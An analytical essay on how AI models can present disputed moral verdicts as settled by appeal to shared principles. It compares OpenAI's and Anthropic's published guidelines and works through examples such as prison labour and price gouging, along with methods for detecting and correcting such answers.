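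The premise in the first reply depends on whether a fetus has the same right to life as a person who has been born. Even if it does, the premise may not follow. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson granted that right for the sake of argument, but argued that a right to life doesn't include a right to use someone else's body. Opponents reply that pregnancy is unlike her examples, because parents have special duties to their children or because abortion kills the fetus rather than merely declining to help it.

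Both sides of the abortion debate can cite respectable legal authorities when they call the other's position a rights violation, so a model can't avoid this choice by relying on international law for a neutral list of violations. The American Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among countries in the Americas, protects the right to life "in general, from the moment of conception". In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee told governments that they may not restrict abortion in ways that put women's lives at risk. France amended its constitution in 2024 to guarantee the freedom to have an abortion.

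OpenAI's other exception covers questions with "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". "Valid" could mean correct, or it could mean that an informed person can hold the view in good faith. On the first reading, anyone who is sure that abortion is murder should think there is no valid opposing perspective on whether it is. On the second, the question stays open however sure the model is of its answer. OpenAI presumably means the second, since it asks for neutrality on euthanasia without suggesting that both sides are correct.

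A model is unlikely to treat abortion as settled, because its training text contains many arguments about it. The exception is more likely to cause problems in less famous disputes. In November 2024 Californians voted on whether to stop prisons from forcing inmates to work. Supporters of the change called the practice slavery, and hardly any voter would have defended slavery, yet about 53 per cent voted to keep the practice. On the same day about 60 per cent of Nevada voters approved a similar change. Nevada's ballot question used the word "slavery" and California's didn't, which may explain some of the difference.

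A model that has learned to condemn slavery without hesitation could easily condemn forced prison labour the same way. Defenders of the practice can answer that slaveholders owned people who had committed no crime, whereas a court imposes a sentence for a limited time and for a reason. Critics can reply that this distinction matters little to a person forced to work for a few cents an hour. Both arguments concern the bridging premise, that forced prison labour is relevantly like slavery, and neither depends on doubting that slavery is wrong.

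### Disputed labels and settled verdicts

People sometimes agree that an act was wrong but dispute what to call it. In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995. It also found that mass killings had taken place elsewhere in Bosnia, including in detention camps, but it did not find those to be genocide because it was not convinced that the evidence showed an intent to destroy a group as such, which the legal definition requires. No judge thought that this legal doubt made murdering prisoners any less wrong.

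| Question | Dispute about the label | Dispute about the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Was slavery in the American South wrong? | None | None |
| Was it wrong to murder prisoners in Bosnian camps? | Was it genocide? | None |
| Is it wrong to force prisoners to work? | Is it slavery? | Yes |
| Is abortion wrong? | Does it violate the right to life? | Yes |

A model that bases its firmness on whether something is a human rights violation is using the middle column, but how settled an answer sounds should depend on the last column. The model could then present a disputed verdict on prison labour as settled, or hedge about the Bosnian camps because lawyers disagree about the word "genocide". OpenAI could avoid both mistakes by telling models to call a verdict settled only when informed people agree on the verdict itself, whatever they call the act. Models would still treat the verdicts on genocide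 and slavery as settled.

Applying that test still takes judgment, but mostly about other people's views. The present wording requires the model to make its own moral judgment, which fits badly with OpenAI's general approach. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that it does not want models to decide which instructions to follow based on their own view of what is good.

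### Examples that every reading gets right

Better examples might make the exception clearer. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October 2026 edition is that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning several considerations favour the same reply. Such examples do not show a model what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

Genocide and slavery have the same weakness as examples, though he was not writing about them in particular. Slavery counts as a rights violation whether the term means whatever international courts condemn, whatever degrades a human being, or whatever nearly everyone condemns. Because the example fits all three readings, a model can't learn from it which one to apply to forced prison labour. It would learn more from seeing slavery and prison labour side by side, with a firm answer to the first and a balanced answer to the second.

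Mowshowitz remarks that few people would disagree with OpenAI's five values, but that the values often conflict. OpenAI concedes that its broad goals can't determine what a model should do when they conflict, and gives this as a reason for writing more specific instructions. But a specific instruction that uses a term such as "fundamental human rights violation" still doesn't fully determine what the model should do.

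Users can also put a contested premise into the question. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle "false or unsupported premises". A user might ask, "Why do some states still violate women's rights by banning abortion?" A model that just lists historical and religious reasons has accepted without comment that the bans violate women's rights. That premise is not clearly false and has plenty of support, so a model that checks only for false or unsupported premises could fail to flag it. A model could mark the premise as contested with a short clause, such as "supporters of these bans would not describe them that way", and then answer the question.

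### Anthropic's standards of honesty

Anthropic relies less than OpenAI on categories of question and more on general standards of honesty, several of which apply to presenting disputed moral verdicts as settled. It asks Claude to express as much confidence as the evidence and reasoning justify. For example, a model with 55 per cent confidence that buying a kidney exploits the seller should not present it as certain that the purchase is wrong.

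Calibration alone would not stop a model from presenting a disputed moral verdict as settled, because a model can be very sure of a contested claim. Suppose Claude were 95 per cent confident, after careful reasoning, that kidney sales are exploitative. It could say so firmly and be well calibrated. But if it added that this isn't a matter of opinion, it would wrongly imply that informed people agree.

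Anthropic's ban on deception fits the fault better, since it covers misleading implicature and selective emphasis as well as outright lies. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it. For example, "Cruelty is wrong, so buying factory-farmed meat is wrong" conveys that anyone who opposes cruelty has to accept the verdict. An answer uses selective emphasis when it dwells on the principle everyone accepts and passes over the disputed premise.

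A ban on deception may miss some of these cases, because deceiving someone usually means trying to give them a false belief. A model that omits a premise only because similar arguments in its training text omitted it may not clearly break the ban. Tests of whether Claude presents disputed moral verdicts as settled by appeal to shared principles should therefore examine what its answers convey rather than what it intends.

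On hot-button issues, Anthropic asks Claude to behave somewhat like a judge or civil servant, who serves people of every political view and doesn't volunteer opinions. It says this reticence is mainly for questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. This criterion is close to the one used above to decide which cases are contested. It also handles abortion better than OpenAI's exception does, because Claude can apply it without first deciding whether anyone's rights are violated.

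The phrase "hot-button issues" could still mislead a model, because politically heated questions aren't always the ones informed people disagree about. Ethicists disagree about kidney sales, but no party campaigns on them. People on television can argue furiously over a claim that nobody who has looked into it believes. A model that learned to be reticent only where it detected anger would present a disputed verdict on kidney sales as settled and hedge on claims that informed people agree are wrong.

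Reticence also covers only Claude's opinion, and a summary without an opinion can still favour one side. Describing abortion laws as "restrictions on women's healthcare" or as "protections for unborn children" accepts one side's premise. Anthropic asks Claude to prefer neutral terms, but in a few disputes every available term favours one side or the other. Claude can then use one and mention that the other side objects to it.

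Anthropic also condemns deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy. Without this guidance, training a model hard against laundering could produce answers like Gemini's about the nuclear war. Openly declining to give an opinion is different, because the user knows that the model has withheld one.

### Shared values in Anthropic's account of ethics

Anthropic does not give Claude a moral theory. It says that by good values it means care for others combined with the practical wisdom to act on it, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". It wants Claude to treat moral questions with the same rigour and humility as open questions of fact.

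When Claude acts, though, Anthropic wants it to keep very close to basic norms that most people share, such as opposition to murder, lying, torture, exploitation and abuse. If Claude reaches a conclusion that seriously conflicts with these norms, it should suspect its reasoning, however convincing each step seems. This is a sensible precaution because people try to argue Claude into helping with crimes.

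Hume's point about moral vocabulary applies to nearly every word on that list. For example, Claude can be strongly committed to opposing exploitation without knowing whether a kidney sale is exploitative. The commitment may even make it more tempting to present a disputed verdict as settled, because a conclusion that Claude describes as opposing exploitation will seem to be supported by the shared norm.

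The precaution could also have counted against Douglass's verdict, depending on how Claude applied it. Most Americans in 1852 would have said that abolishing slavery at once conflicted with their values, yet the verdict followed from a principle they professed. Anthropic allows Claude to reach unusual conclusions when discussing ethics, and asks it to be conventional mainly in its actions. Under that rule, a model in Rochester could have argued for abolition but might not have helped anyone escape to Canada.

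### What a thousand Americans agreed on in 2023

Anthropic had earlier asked the public to write the principles. In 2023, working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Participants largely agreed on most statements. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a constitution, trained a small model on it, and published a comparison with its own principles at the time. One principle in the comparison is to choose the response that least endorses "torture, slavery, or cruelty".

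High agreement of this kind shows that hardly anyone wants a chatbot to endorse cruelty, which few people doubted. It also gives a company a partial answer to the charge that it imposed its own values. But the participants, like the voters in Prothro and Grigg's survey, agreed only on general statements. They did not vote on whether cages for hens are cruel or whether prison labour is slavery.

The training method still required those questions to be answered. A model compared two replies to the same prompt and picked the one that better fitted a principle, and Anthropic used these choices to train the final model. Suppose a user asks whether it is all right to keep hens in small cages. Reply A calls the practice cruel and wrong, and reply B calls it acceptable because it keeps eggs cheap. If the comparing model estimates a 30 per cent chance that the cages are cruel, then B has a 30 per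 cent chance of endorsing cruelty, while A has none because it condemns the practice. The model should therefore pick A every time.

In this example, a premise that the model considers more likely false than true produces the same training signal as one it is certain of. The final model learns to condemn cages, even though nobody has written down, defended or voted on the claim that cages are cruel. Other principles, particularly any that require balance, can have the opposite effect, so the effect in a real system would be weaker. It would also depend on which replies the model compared. Still, this is one way public agreement on a principle could lead to a confident verdict on a case the public never considered.

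OpenAI has also consulted people. In announcing the February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, it described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules. Either company could learn more by showing people replies about particular cases and asking whether each reply presents its verdict as more settled than it is. People would almost certainly agree less about these cases than about general rules, and the cases where agreement dropped would help show which premises are contested.

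### Testing whether models follow written principles

OpenAI says, as it did about the 2025 edition, that its models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 edition of its guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *SpecEval* (2025) roughly measured how well 16 earlier models followed the principles their developers had published at the time. It generated prompts to test each principle and used AI models to judge whether the replies complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's constitution 84 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent.

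Those models are old, and OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026. The figures are also hard to interpret when a principle is vague. A judge might fail a reply because the reply violated the principle, or because the model and the judge interpreted the principle differently, as with "prejudice" in the animal welfare test.

An audit of this kind could miss contested verdicts presented as settled. For example, a model might answer 100 prompts about human rights, 90 on settled questions and 10 on prison labour, and firmly condemn a rights violation every time, treating prison labour as slavery. A judge that also regards prison labour as slavery would give it 100 per cent, while one that regards it as fair punishment would give it 90 per cent. Neither score would show that the model had presented a contested verdict as settled. Models from the same company probably interpret many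 principles the same way, so a company that uses its own model as the judge is especially likely to get the 100 per cent score.

One remedy would be to use several judges that interpret the rule differently, and to treat their disagreement as a sign that the rule is unclear. The prompts they disagree on would be good candidates for new examples in the document.

### The case for broad principles

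Anthropic generally prefers not to address these problems by replacing its principles with a long list of questions marked "settled" or "contested". It explains that rules can't anticipate every situation, and that they lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly where they don't serve their purpose. A list that included euthanasia and abortion could easily omit kidney sales. It would also go out of date, as a list from 1852 would have marked slavery "contested".

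Anthropic's other reason is that a model trained on a narrow rule might learn something broader from it. In its example, Claude is trained always to recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this isn't in the person's interest. Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to, and behave accordingly elsewhere. Similarly, a model trained never to take a side on a list of 500 moral questions might learn to treat moral questions as dangerous, and so answer evasively about the bomb and the slur.

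People can also agree on broad principles more easily than on detailed ones, as Sunstein observed of lawmakers. A company could not write a detailed rule on abortion that satisfied its customers in both California and El Salvador, but it could tell its models everywhere to report disagreement accurately.

Anthropic acknowledges that detailed rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder for users to talk a model out of. OpenAI adds that deriving every answer from high-level principles during a conversation would be impractical. Precise rules also help outsiders, who can hold a company to a rule they understand. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, argues that if Anthropic considers its constitution inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version that suits the public better. Anthropic does provide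 a summary, but a few lines on each section can't show readers how Claude is supposed to tell a settled question from a contested one.

A company can use firm rules for some parts of the problem and leave others to the model's judgment. Anthropic thinks firm rules make most sense when mistakes are very costly, when a model's own judgment may not be robust enough, or when people would otherwise exploit the lack of a rule. The second condition seems to apply to moral verdicts, given how often van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed models' verdicts just by retelling the story. A company could therefore let the model judge the moral question but give it a firm rule about reporting agreement, such as "never state or imply that informed people agree on a moral verdict unless they do". A model could follow that rule whether it took sides or stayed neutral, without first deciding whose rights had been violated.

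## Finding and correcting the fault in an answer

A rule against overstating agreement is useful only if someone can tell when an answer breaks it. In this constructed reply, a user has asked whether it is wrong for shops to raise their prices after a hurricane:

> Yes. Exploitation is wrong, so raising prices after a hurricane is wrong. Families who have lost power and water can't wait for a better offer, and no decent person would defend a shop that cashes in on that.

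### Taking the argument apart

The first step is to mark the verdict and everything that suggests how settled it is. The verdict is that raising prices after a hurricane is wrong. The remark about decent people is the clearest claim of agreement, and the word "so" suggests that nothing more needs saying. Counting confident words, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did, would miss both.

Then write out the argument:

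- Principle: it is wrong to exploit people.
- Bridging premise: a shop that raises its prices after a hurricane exploits its customers.
- Verdict: it is wrong for a shop to raise its prices after a hurricane.

The reply offers some support for the bridging premise by pointing out that the families can't wait. But a patient who needs life-saving surgery can't wait either. A surgeon who charges her a reasonable fee hardly exploits her, according to the 2012 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001).

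Writing the premise in full also shows how much it covers. It includes a shop that charges 10 per cent more for water after a hurricane because its supplier raised the price by 10 per cent, which practically nobody would call exploitation. The reply is presumably about something worse, such as a shop that doubles the price of the bottles already on its shelves. Testing the premise on that case is fairer, with a separate note that the verdict is too broad.

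### Measuring agreement on each part

A survey should cover the principle and the premise in separate questions. "Is it wrong to exploit people?" will get nearly unanimous agreement, while "Does a shop that doubles the price of water after a hurricane exploit its customers?" will get less. Asking "Is price gouging wrong?" would combine the two, and "gouging" already sounds like an accusation. Philosophers sometimes use the term for the price increases themselves, as the COVID-19 paper *Crisis Prices* does, but people answering a survey may not.

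No one appears to have asked those two questions about a hurricane in a survey. In the nearest well-known result, from 1986, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported that 82 per cent of respondents thought it unfair for a hardware shop to raise the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Most people would probably say the same about raising the price of water after a hurricane.

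That doesn't make the premise settled, because informed people dispute it in good faith. In *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski (2008) acknowledges that most people think the practice is immoral but argues that they are largely mistaken. He rejects the claims that laws against price gouging are justified, that price gouging is wrong even if it should be legal, and that it reflects badly on the character of the people who do it. The constructed reply makes the second claim and implies the third.

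Jeremy Snyder disagrees, arguing in *What's the Matter with Price Gouging?* (2009) that gouging fails to respect people because it undercuts equitable access to essential goods. He does not base this on economic inefficiency, and according to Giberson's blog post about the exchange, *Price Gouging*, he accepts that markets generally allocate resources efficiently, even after a disaster. Zwolinski's response, *Price Gouging, Non-Worseness, and Distributive Justice* (2009), argues that price gouging has to be compared with the realistic alternatives, and that the ones Snyder proposes are less just than market prices.

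Suppose a shop has 20 generators and 60 people want one. At $1,500 each, a diabetic pensioner who needs to keep her insulin cold may lose out to a man who wants to save a freezer full of steaks. Snyder's argument condemns this kind of result. But if the shop keeps its usual price of $600, the first 20 people in the queue get the generators, and the pensioner may be 35th. A defender of higher prices can add that at $1,500 somebody might drive in another 20 from the next state. A critic can answer that the shop could serve people with medical needs first. The two sides can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether charging $1,500 takes unfair advantage of anyone.

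### Replacing "exploitation" with its definitions

The 2012 revision of the encyclopedia entry quotes 16 definitions of exploitation and notes that people tend to use the concept without much analysis, as if its meaning and moral force were obvious. A checker can test an argument by replacing the word with each definition in both the principle and the premise. The table does this with shortened versions of five common definitions, for a shop that doubles the price of the water on its shelves.

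| "Exploiting someone" means | "It is wrong" | "The shop does it" |
|---|---|---|
| Using their vulnerability for one's own benefit | False without exceptions | True |
| Taking unfair advantage of them | Almost uncontested | Contested |
| Harming them by using them as a tool for one's own gain | Almost uncontested | Depends on what counts as harm |
| Using substantial coercion to make an unequal exchange | Almost uncontested | Hard to defend |
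| Charging far too much when they have no reasonable alternative | Widely accepted, but disputed | True of some shops |

The first definition fits the surgeon, but it also fits a chess player who uses an opponent's weak defence, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2022 revision). So using vulnerability is not always wrong. The second definition includes a moral judgment, which makes the principle uncontroversial. The whole dispute is then over the premise, as it was with "discrimination" in the argument about affirmative action.

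Under the third definition, the answer depends on what the customer's situation is compared with. A customer who pays $4 for water she would have bought for $10 is better off than if the shop had stayed shut, but worse off than if it had charged the usual $2. Someone who says the shop harmed her has to explain why the second comparison is the right one. The fourth definition fits badly because the storm, rather than the shop, took away the customer's other options.

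The last definition is useful because it picks out some sellers and not others. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke drew a similar line. He thought a corn merchant could justly charge more in Dunkirk during a near famine than in Ostend, provided the buyers could afford it, because the just price was whatever the local market set. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100. The captain, unlike the corn buyers, faces a price set for him alone. After a hurricane, a dozen competing shops are more like the corn market, while a shop with the only water in town is more like the anchor seller.

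Some philosophers doubt the principle even in cases like the captain's. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* describes a puzzle known as the nonworseness problem. Suppose a man would wrong nobody by keeping his spare generator in the garage. If he instead sells it for $1,500 to a neighbour who would have paid $2,000, she is $500 better off. It seems odd that he could wrong her by selling it when that is better for her than keeping it, which he was free to do. The paper also argues that people validly consent in many standard cases of exploitation, and that if such consent makes a deal permissible, these cases are not wrong. So a checker should not assume that "exploitation is wrong" is uncontested in every sense.

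Research on how people use the word "exploitation" can narrow the list of definitions. Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *What exploitation is*, asked about 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public to rate short scenarios from 0 (not at all exploitative) to 100. According to the study's registration, *How Do Philosophers Understand Exploitation?*, each philosopher saw 10 scenarios, with the option of 10 more, from a pool of 31 about making, buying and selling mugs. Ratings rose when one side gained more than the other and when one side had a monopoly, and when both were true they rose by more than the two effects combined. Philosophers and the public largely agreed.

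These results suggest that most people would call a lone shop's large mark-up more exploitative than a general rise in prices. A defender of the shop could also cite them, because power that came from an earlier injustice made a deal seem much more exploitative, while bad luck, such as a hurricane, had a much weaker effect. But it would be rash to apply the ratings directly to drinking water, because people need water to survive and don't need a mug.

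Agreement about what a word means also doesn't show that people agree about cases. In Jacobin's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* (2026), the researchers report that participants on the left and right gave similar accounts of exploitation, which they call "a striking vindication of the Left's structural critique of economic relations". But people can agree that exploitation is the unjust use of power for gain and still disagree about whether an ordinary employer uses power unjustly. A critique of capitalism needs the further premise that ordinary employers do, which ratings of mug sales don't establish.

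### Asking for the opposite verdict

The last check uses the model itself. In a new conversation, ask it to explain why raising prices after a hurricane is not wrong, and see which principle it cites. It might produce this constructed reply:

> Exploitation is wrong, and frozen prices make it easy. The first customer buys every battery at the old price and resells them in the car park for triple.

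Locke argued that if a corn merchant charged too little, speculators would buy his stock and resell it. If the same principle plausibly supports both verdicts in a dispute, it can't decide between them, and the answer needs to explain the premise that does.

Perhaps more often, the second reply will cite a different principle, such as that people may set their own price for what they own. This suggests that the original answer left out a competing consideration, which a correction should mention. Because a single reply could be a fluke, the tester could ask for each verdict in 20 new conversations and count the principles cited to see which pattern is typical.

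VAL-Bench found that many models will argue either side of a controversy on request, so a fluent defence doesn't show that the model has no view of its own. Nor does it show that the question is open, since a model could probably write a few sentences defending the sale of pond water to storm victims as drinking water. Running the whole procedure on that verdict too gives a useful control. The principle is the same, but no informed person would deny that the seller takes unfair advantage of his customers, so an answer can condemn him without qualification, and a checker who flags that answer is being too strict.

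### Rewriting the answer

This constructed reply keeps the principle and states the premise:

> I think it can be. Exploiting people is wrong, and a shop that charges five times the usual price for the only drinking water in town seems to me to exploit its customers, because they need the water and can't buy it anywhere else. Some philosophers and economists disagree, even about a case like that. They say the customers are still better off than if the shop had stayed shut, and that high prices discourage hoarding and bring in more supplies.

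The verdict is now narrower because the substitutions showed that the charge of exploitation is most plausible when a lone seller sets an extreme price. The reply gives a reason for calling this exploitation and reports disagreement about that claim. It still takes a side, so the same correction would have left someone in 1852 free to argue against slavery. A company that wants its model to stay neutral could replace "I think it can be" and "seems to me" with a sentence about what critics of price rises believe.

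Two quicker repairs don't work. One is to add "although some people disagree" to the end of the original. The reader learns that there is a dispute but not what it is about, and might conclude that some people favour exploitation. The other is to soften everything, including the principle, as in "Many would say that exploitation can be problematic." That makes a claim nearly everyone accepts sound doubtful and leaves the disputed one unstated.

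A correction can also disappear later in the conversation, which the test of challenging a model and then repeating the question can detect.

### Software that recognises moral appeals

Nobody can work through thousands of answers this way by hand. No tool carries out the whole procedure, but researchers have built and tested software for parts of it.

The first step is to find the answers worth checking. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,503 short German passages from sources such as newspapers, parliamentary debates and Wikipedia discussions, each labelled for whether it contains a "moralization". A moralization is a persuasive strategy that invokes moral values to describe a controversial topic and to demand a particular action or judgment. In practice, a passage needs a moral value, a stated or implied demand, and an argumentative link between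 the two. One example says that everyone should stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals.

Under Becker and colleagues' labels, the constructed reply about hurricanes would count as a moralization, but so would its corrected version and a long, careful argument that defends every premise. They say they do not aim to judge moralizations as good or bad. Their labels don't record whether the link between the value and the demand is contested, which is what matters for laundering. A detector trained on the corpus could therefore reduce the number of answers to check, but it couldn't identify which of them contain the fault.

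Even this narrower task is hard. Two people with a background in linguistics, working independently, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three experts and two student assistants, with different amounts of experience on the project, later labelled 150 of the passages. The experts labelled 38 per cent of them as moralizations on average, the student assistants 23 to 24 per cent, and the models 59 per cent.

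The researchers tested five models with seven sets of instructions and scored the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of a model's flags that are right) with recall (the share of real cases it flags). Each model did far better with a detailed definition than with minimal instructions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, rose from 0.36 to 0.70. A model from the company Cohere got the best score, 0.78. Adding worked examples or asking for an explanation did not consistently help. The models tested are now old or were small, so current ones may do better.

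Becker and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on surface cues. The models often flagged neutral passages that contained words such as "duty" or "responsibility", and they missed moralizations mainly when the demand was implicit. Moral vocabulary is usually a good cue, however. Among the passages that people and models most clearly agreed were moralizations, 90 per cent contained at least five moral words, compared with 25 per cent of those they agreed were not.

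A detector that depends on such words would catch "Exploitation is wrong, so raising prices after a hurricane is wrong." It might well miss this constructed reply, which conveys the same verdict just as firmly:

> A shop can't do that to families who have just lost everything. Everybody knows that.

Models can apparently identify the demand in a moral passage, even if they are less reliable at telling whether the passage is a moralization at all. The researchers had models state the demand in each of 73 moralizations, including ones where it was only implied, and two people rated the results for accuracy. The average rating was 4.27 out of 5, with no notable difference between stated and implied demands. This makes models useful for marking the verdict, the first step of the procedure.

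### Models that write out the premises

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested something closer to finding a bridging premise. They took arguments from three encyclopedia articles on the main schools of moral theory and had a reviewer discard the badly formed ones, about a third. They then gave a model the premises and asked for the conclusion (a forward question), or gave it the conclusion and asked for the premises (a backward question). Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged which answers matched the reference argument.

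Twelve models had low F1 scores, between 0.39 and 0.51, in large part because of the format of their answers. The instructions were to list all the conclusions that the premises support, so models often listed several when the reference had one. If a model lists four conclusions and one is right, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.25, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.4. That is about as low as the weakest models' scores, even though the model found the right conclusion. In another case, the reference conclusion was that deception and breaking promises are both wrong, and models that gave this as two separate claims could score zero.

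Kierans and colleagues then changed the instructions for five models. Telling the models how many premises to find made the biggest difference. Claude Opus 4.5's score on backward questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 0.52 to 0.68. With the best format for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68 overall. The researchers chose those formats after seeing the results, so they regard these scores as an upper bound. With a single improved format for every model, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

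These scores are hard to assess because no people have taken the test. The judge agreed only moderately with a human rater (kappa of about 0.52). A single model wrote all the reference arguments, so a different but equally good reconstruction could lose marks.

The larger limitation for checking answers is that the article contained most of the premises, whereas an answer that presents a disputed verdict as settled leaves out the premise that matters. When the researchers removed the source text from forward questions, most scores barely fell and some rose, which they take to mean that models already knew these famous arguments. A model might do equally well on price gouging, which philosophers have written about for years, but badly on a new dispute, such as who should get the parking spaces outside a school.

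The experiments also suggest how to word the request. "List everything this argument assumes" tends to produce a long list in which the disputed premise is easy to overlook. Asking for exactly one claim is also risky, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell to 0.20 when Kierans and colleagues asked for a single conclusion. A tester could ask for up to three premises that an opponent might reject and have a person choose among them.

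### Fallacy datasets and matched prompts

Earlier work tried to detect bad arguments by type. LOGIC, a dataset that Jin and colleagues published in 2022, contains about 2,400 examples of 13 kinds of fallacy, many of them from teaching materials. In 2024, Helwe and colleagues published MAFALDA, which merges several earlier collections under one scheme of 23 fallacies. It includes 200 texts with new human labels and allows more than one correct label for a passage, since people often disagree about which fallacy a passage contains.

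Both schemes include equivocation, so they cover one way a contested premise can go unnoticed. Neither has a label for an argument with an unstated premise that informed people dispute, and there is a reason for this omission. A reader can spot a personal attack from the text alone, but needs outside facts about philosophers and economists to tell whether the premise about price rises is contested.

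Matched prompts provide indirect evidence of those facts. Anthropic's paired-prompt test of political even-handedness, released in November 2025, gives a model requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. Another model grades whether the replies match in quality and engagement, and whether they acknowledge opposing views. A tester could do the same here by asking one model, in separate prompts, to explain why raising prices after a hurricane is wrong and why it isn't. If the model states its premise in only one reply, the comparison will reveal a slant.

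The grader has to check each reply for its missing premise as well as compare the pair, because a model can treat both sides identically and still get both replies wrong. For example, it might answer one request with "Exploitation is wrong, so it's wrong" and the other with "People may charge what they like for their own goods, so it's fine." Both replies present a disputed verdict as if an accepted principle settled it.

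### How many flagged answers are at fault

Suppose someone runs a detector for the fault itself on 1,000 answers to moral questions, 50 of which have the fault. It catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 950. These numbers are invented, but a detector this good would be an achievement, given how the models did on the simpler task of spotting moralizations.

| | At fault | Not at fault | Total |
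|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged answers, about 30 per cent, are at fault. Most are sound because the detector checks far more sound answers than faulty ones. A company that automatically rewrote every flagged answer would alter 95 sound ones to fix 40, and it might add hedges to answers that were rightly firm, such as one about selling pond water.

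The raw count also overstates how common the fault is. The detector flags 13.5 per cent of the answers when only 5 per cent are at fault. A tester who knows the detection rate and the false alarm rate can correct for this by subtracting the false alarm rate from the share flagged and dividing by the difference between the two rates: (0.135 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05. The uncorrected count also understates differences between models. A second model with twice as many faults, 100 in 1,000, would get 80 + 90 = 170 flags, only about a quarter more than the first model's 135.

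A second check on the flagged answers helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If it is equally accurate, it would again flag 32 of the 40 faulty answers and about 10 of the 95 sound ones, so roughly 77 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. Running the same model twice won't provide this independence, because the model will tend to repeat its mistakes.

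These calculations assume that somebody knows which answers are at fault. The Moralization Corpus shows how uncertain such labels can be. About 18 per cent of passages in most of the corpus are labelled as moralizations, compared with 45 per cent in the test set, where three experts reviewed passages that annotators had first labelled neutral. If people overlook laundered answers as easily, a detector could look accurate because the people who labelled its test data missed the same cases it did.

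### A judge that shares the premise

A model used to judge answers at scale can rely on the same hidden premise as the answers it checks, like the one that treated prison labour as slavery. A judge that assumes raising prices after a hurricane is exploitation may even fault the corrected reply for giving profiteers a hearing.

Testers can plant faults to measure whether a judge catches them equally well on both sides of a dispute. They could write 25 pairs of answers that present a disputed moral verdict as settled, with one answer in each pair condemning a practice and the other defending it in the same style. Suppose the judge catches 22 of the 25 answers that defend practices such as higher prices and kidney sales, but only 12 of the 25 that condemn them. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, and it shows which premises the judge shares. The testers should also include some sound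 answers on each side, because a judge that flagged everything would get a perfect score on the planted faults.

It also helps to ask the judge model "Which claim in this argument would an informed opponent reject, and is it stated?" instead of "Is this answer fair?", because a judge can rate any answer as fair if it matches its own verdict. The more specific question produces a reply that a person can check, even if the judge's verdict goes against the opponent. When the judge can't name such a claim, a person who holds the opposing view gives a better second opinion than another model.

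Surveys avoid the judge's bias, but they measure how many people agree, not how good their reasons are. The 82 per cent who thought it unfair to raise the price of snow shovels may have included people who had weighed the argument about supply and people who had never heard it. Support for banning slaughterhouses shrank when researchers checked what respondents had understood, and opinion on price rises might change just as much. Even a survey of philosophers would give equal weight to someone who has published on the subject and someone who has never thought about it.

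A tester can partly fix this by showing respondents the best argument on each side, then asking those who reject the premise why they do. Suppose 90 of 100 people say the shop exploits its customers. If the other 10 can only say that they dislike being told what to think, the tester has little reason to call the premise contested. If three of them explain that the customers would have been worse off if the shop had been shut, and the 90 have no reply they agree on, the answer should mention the dispute.
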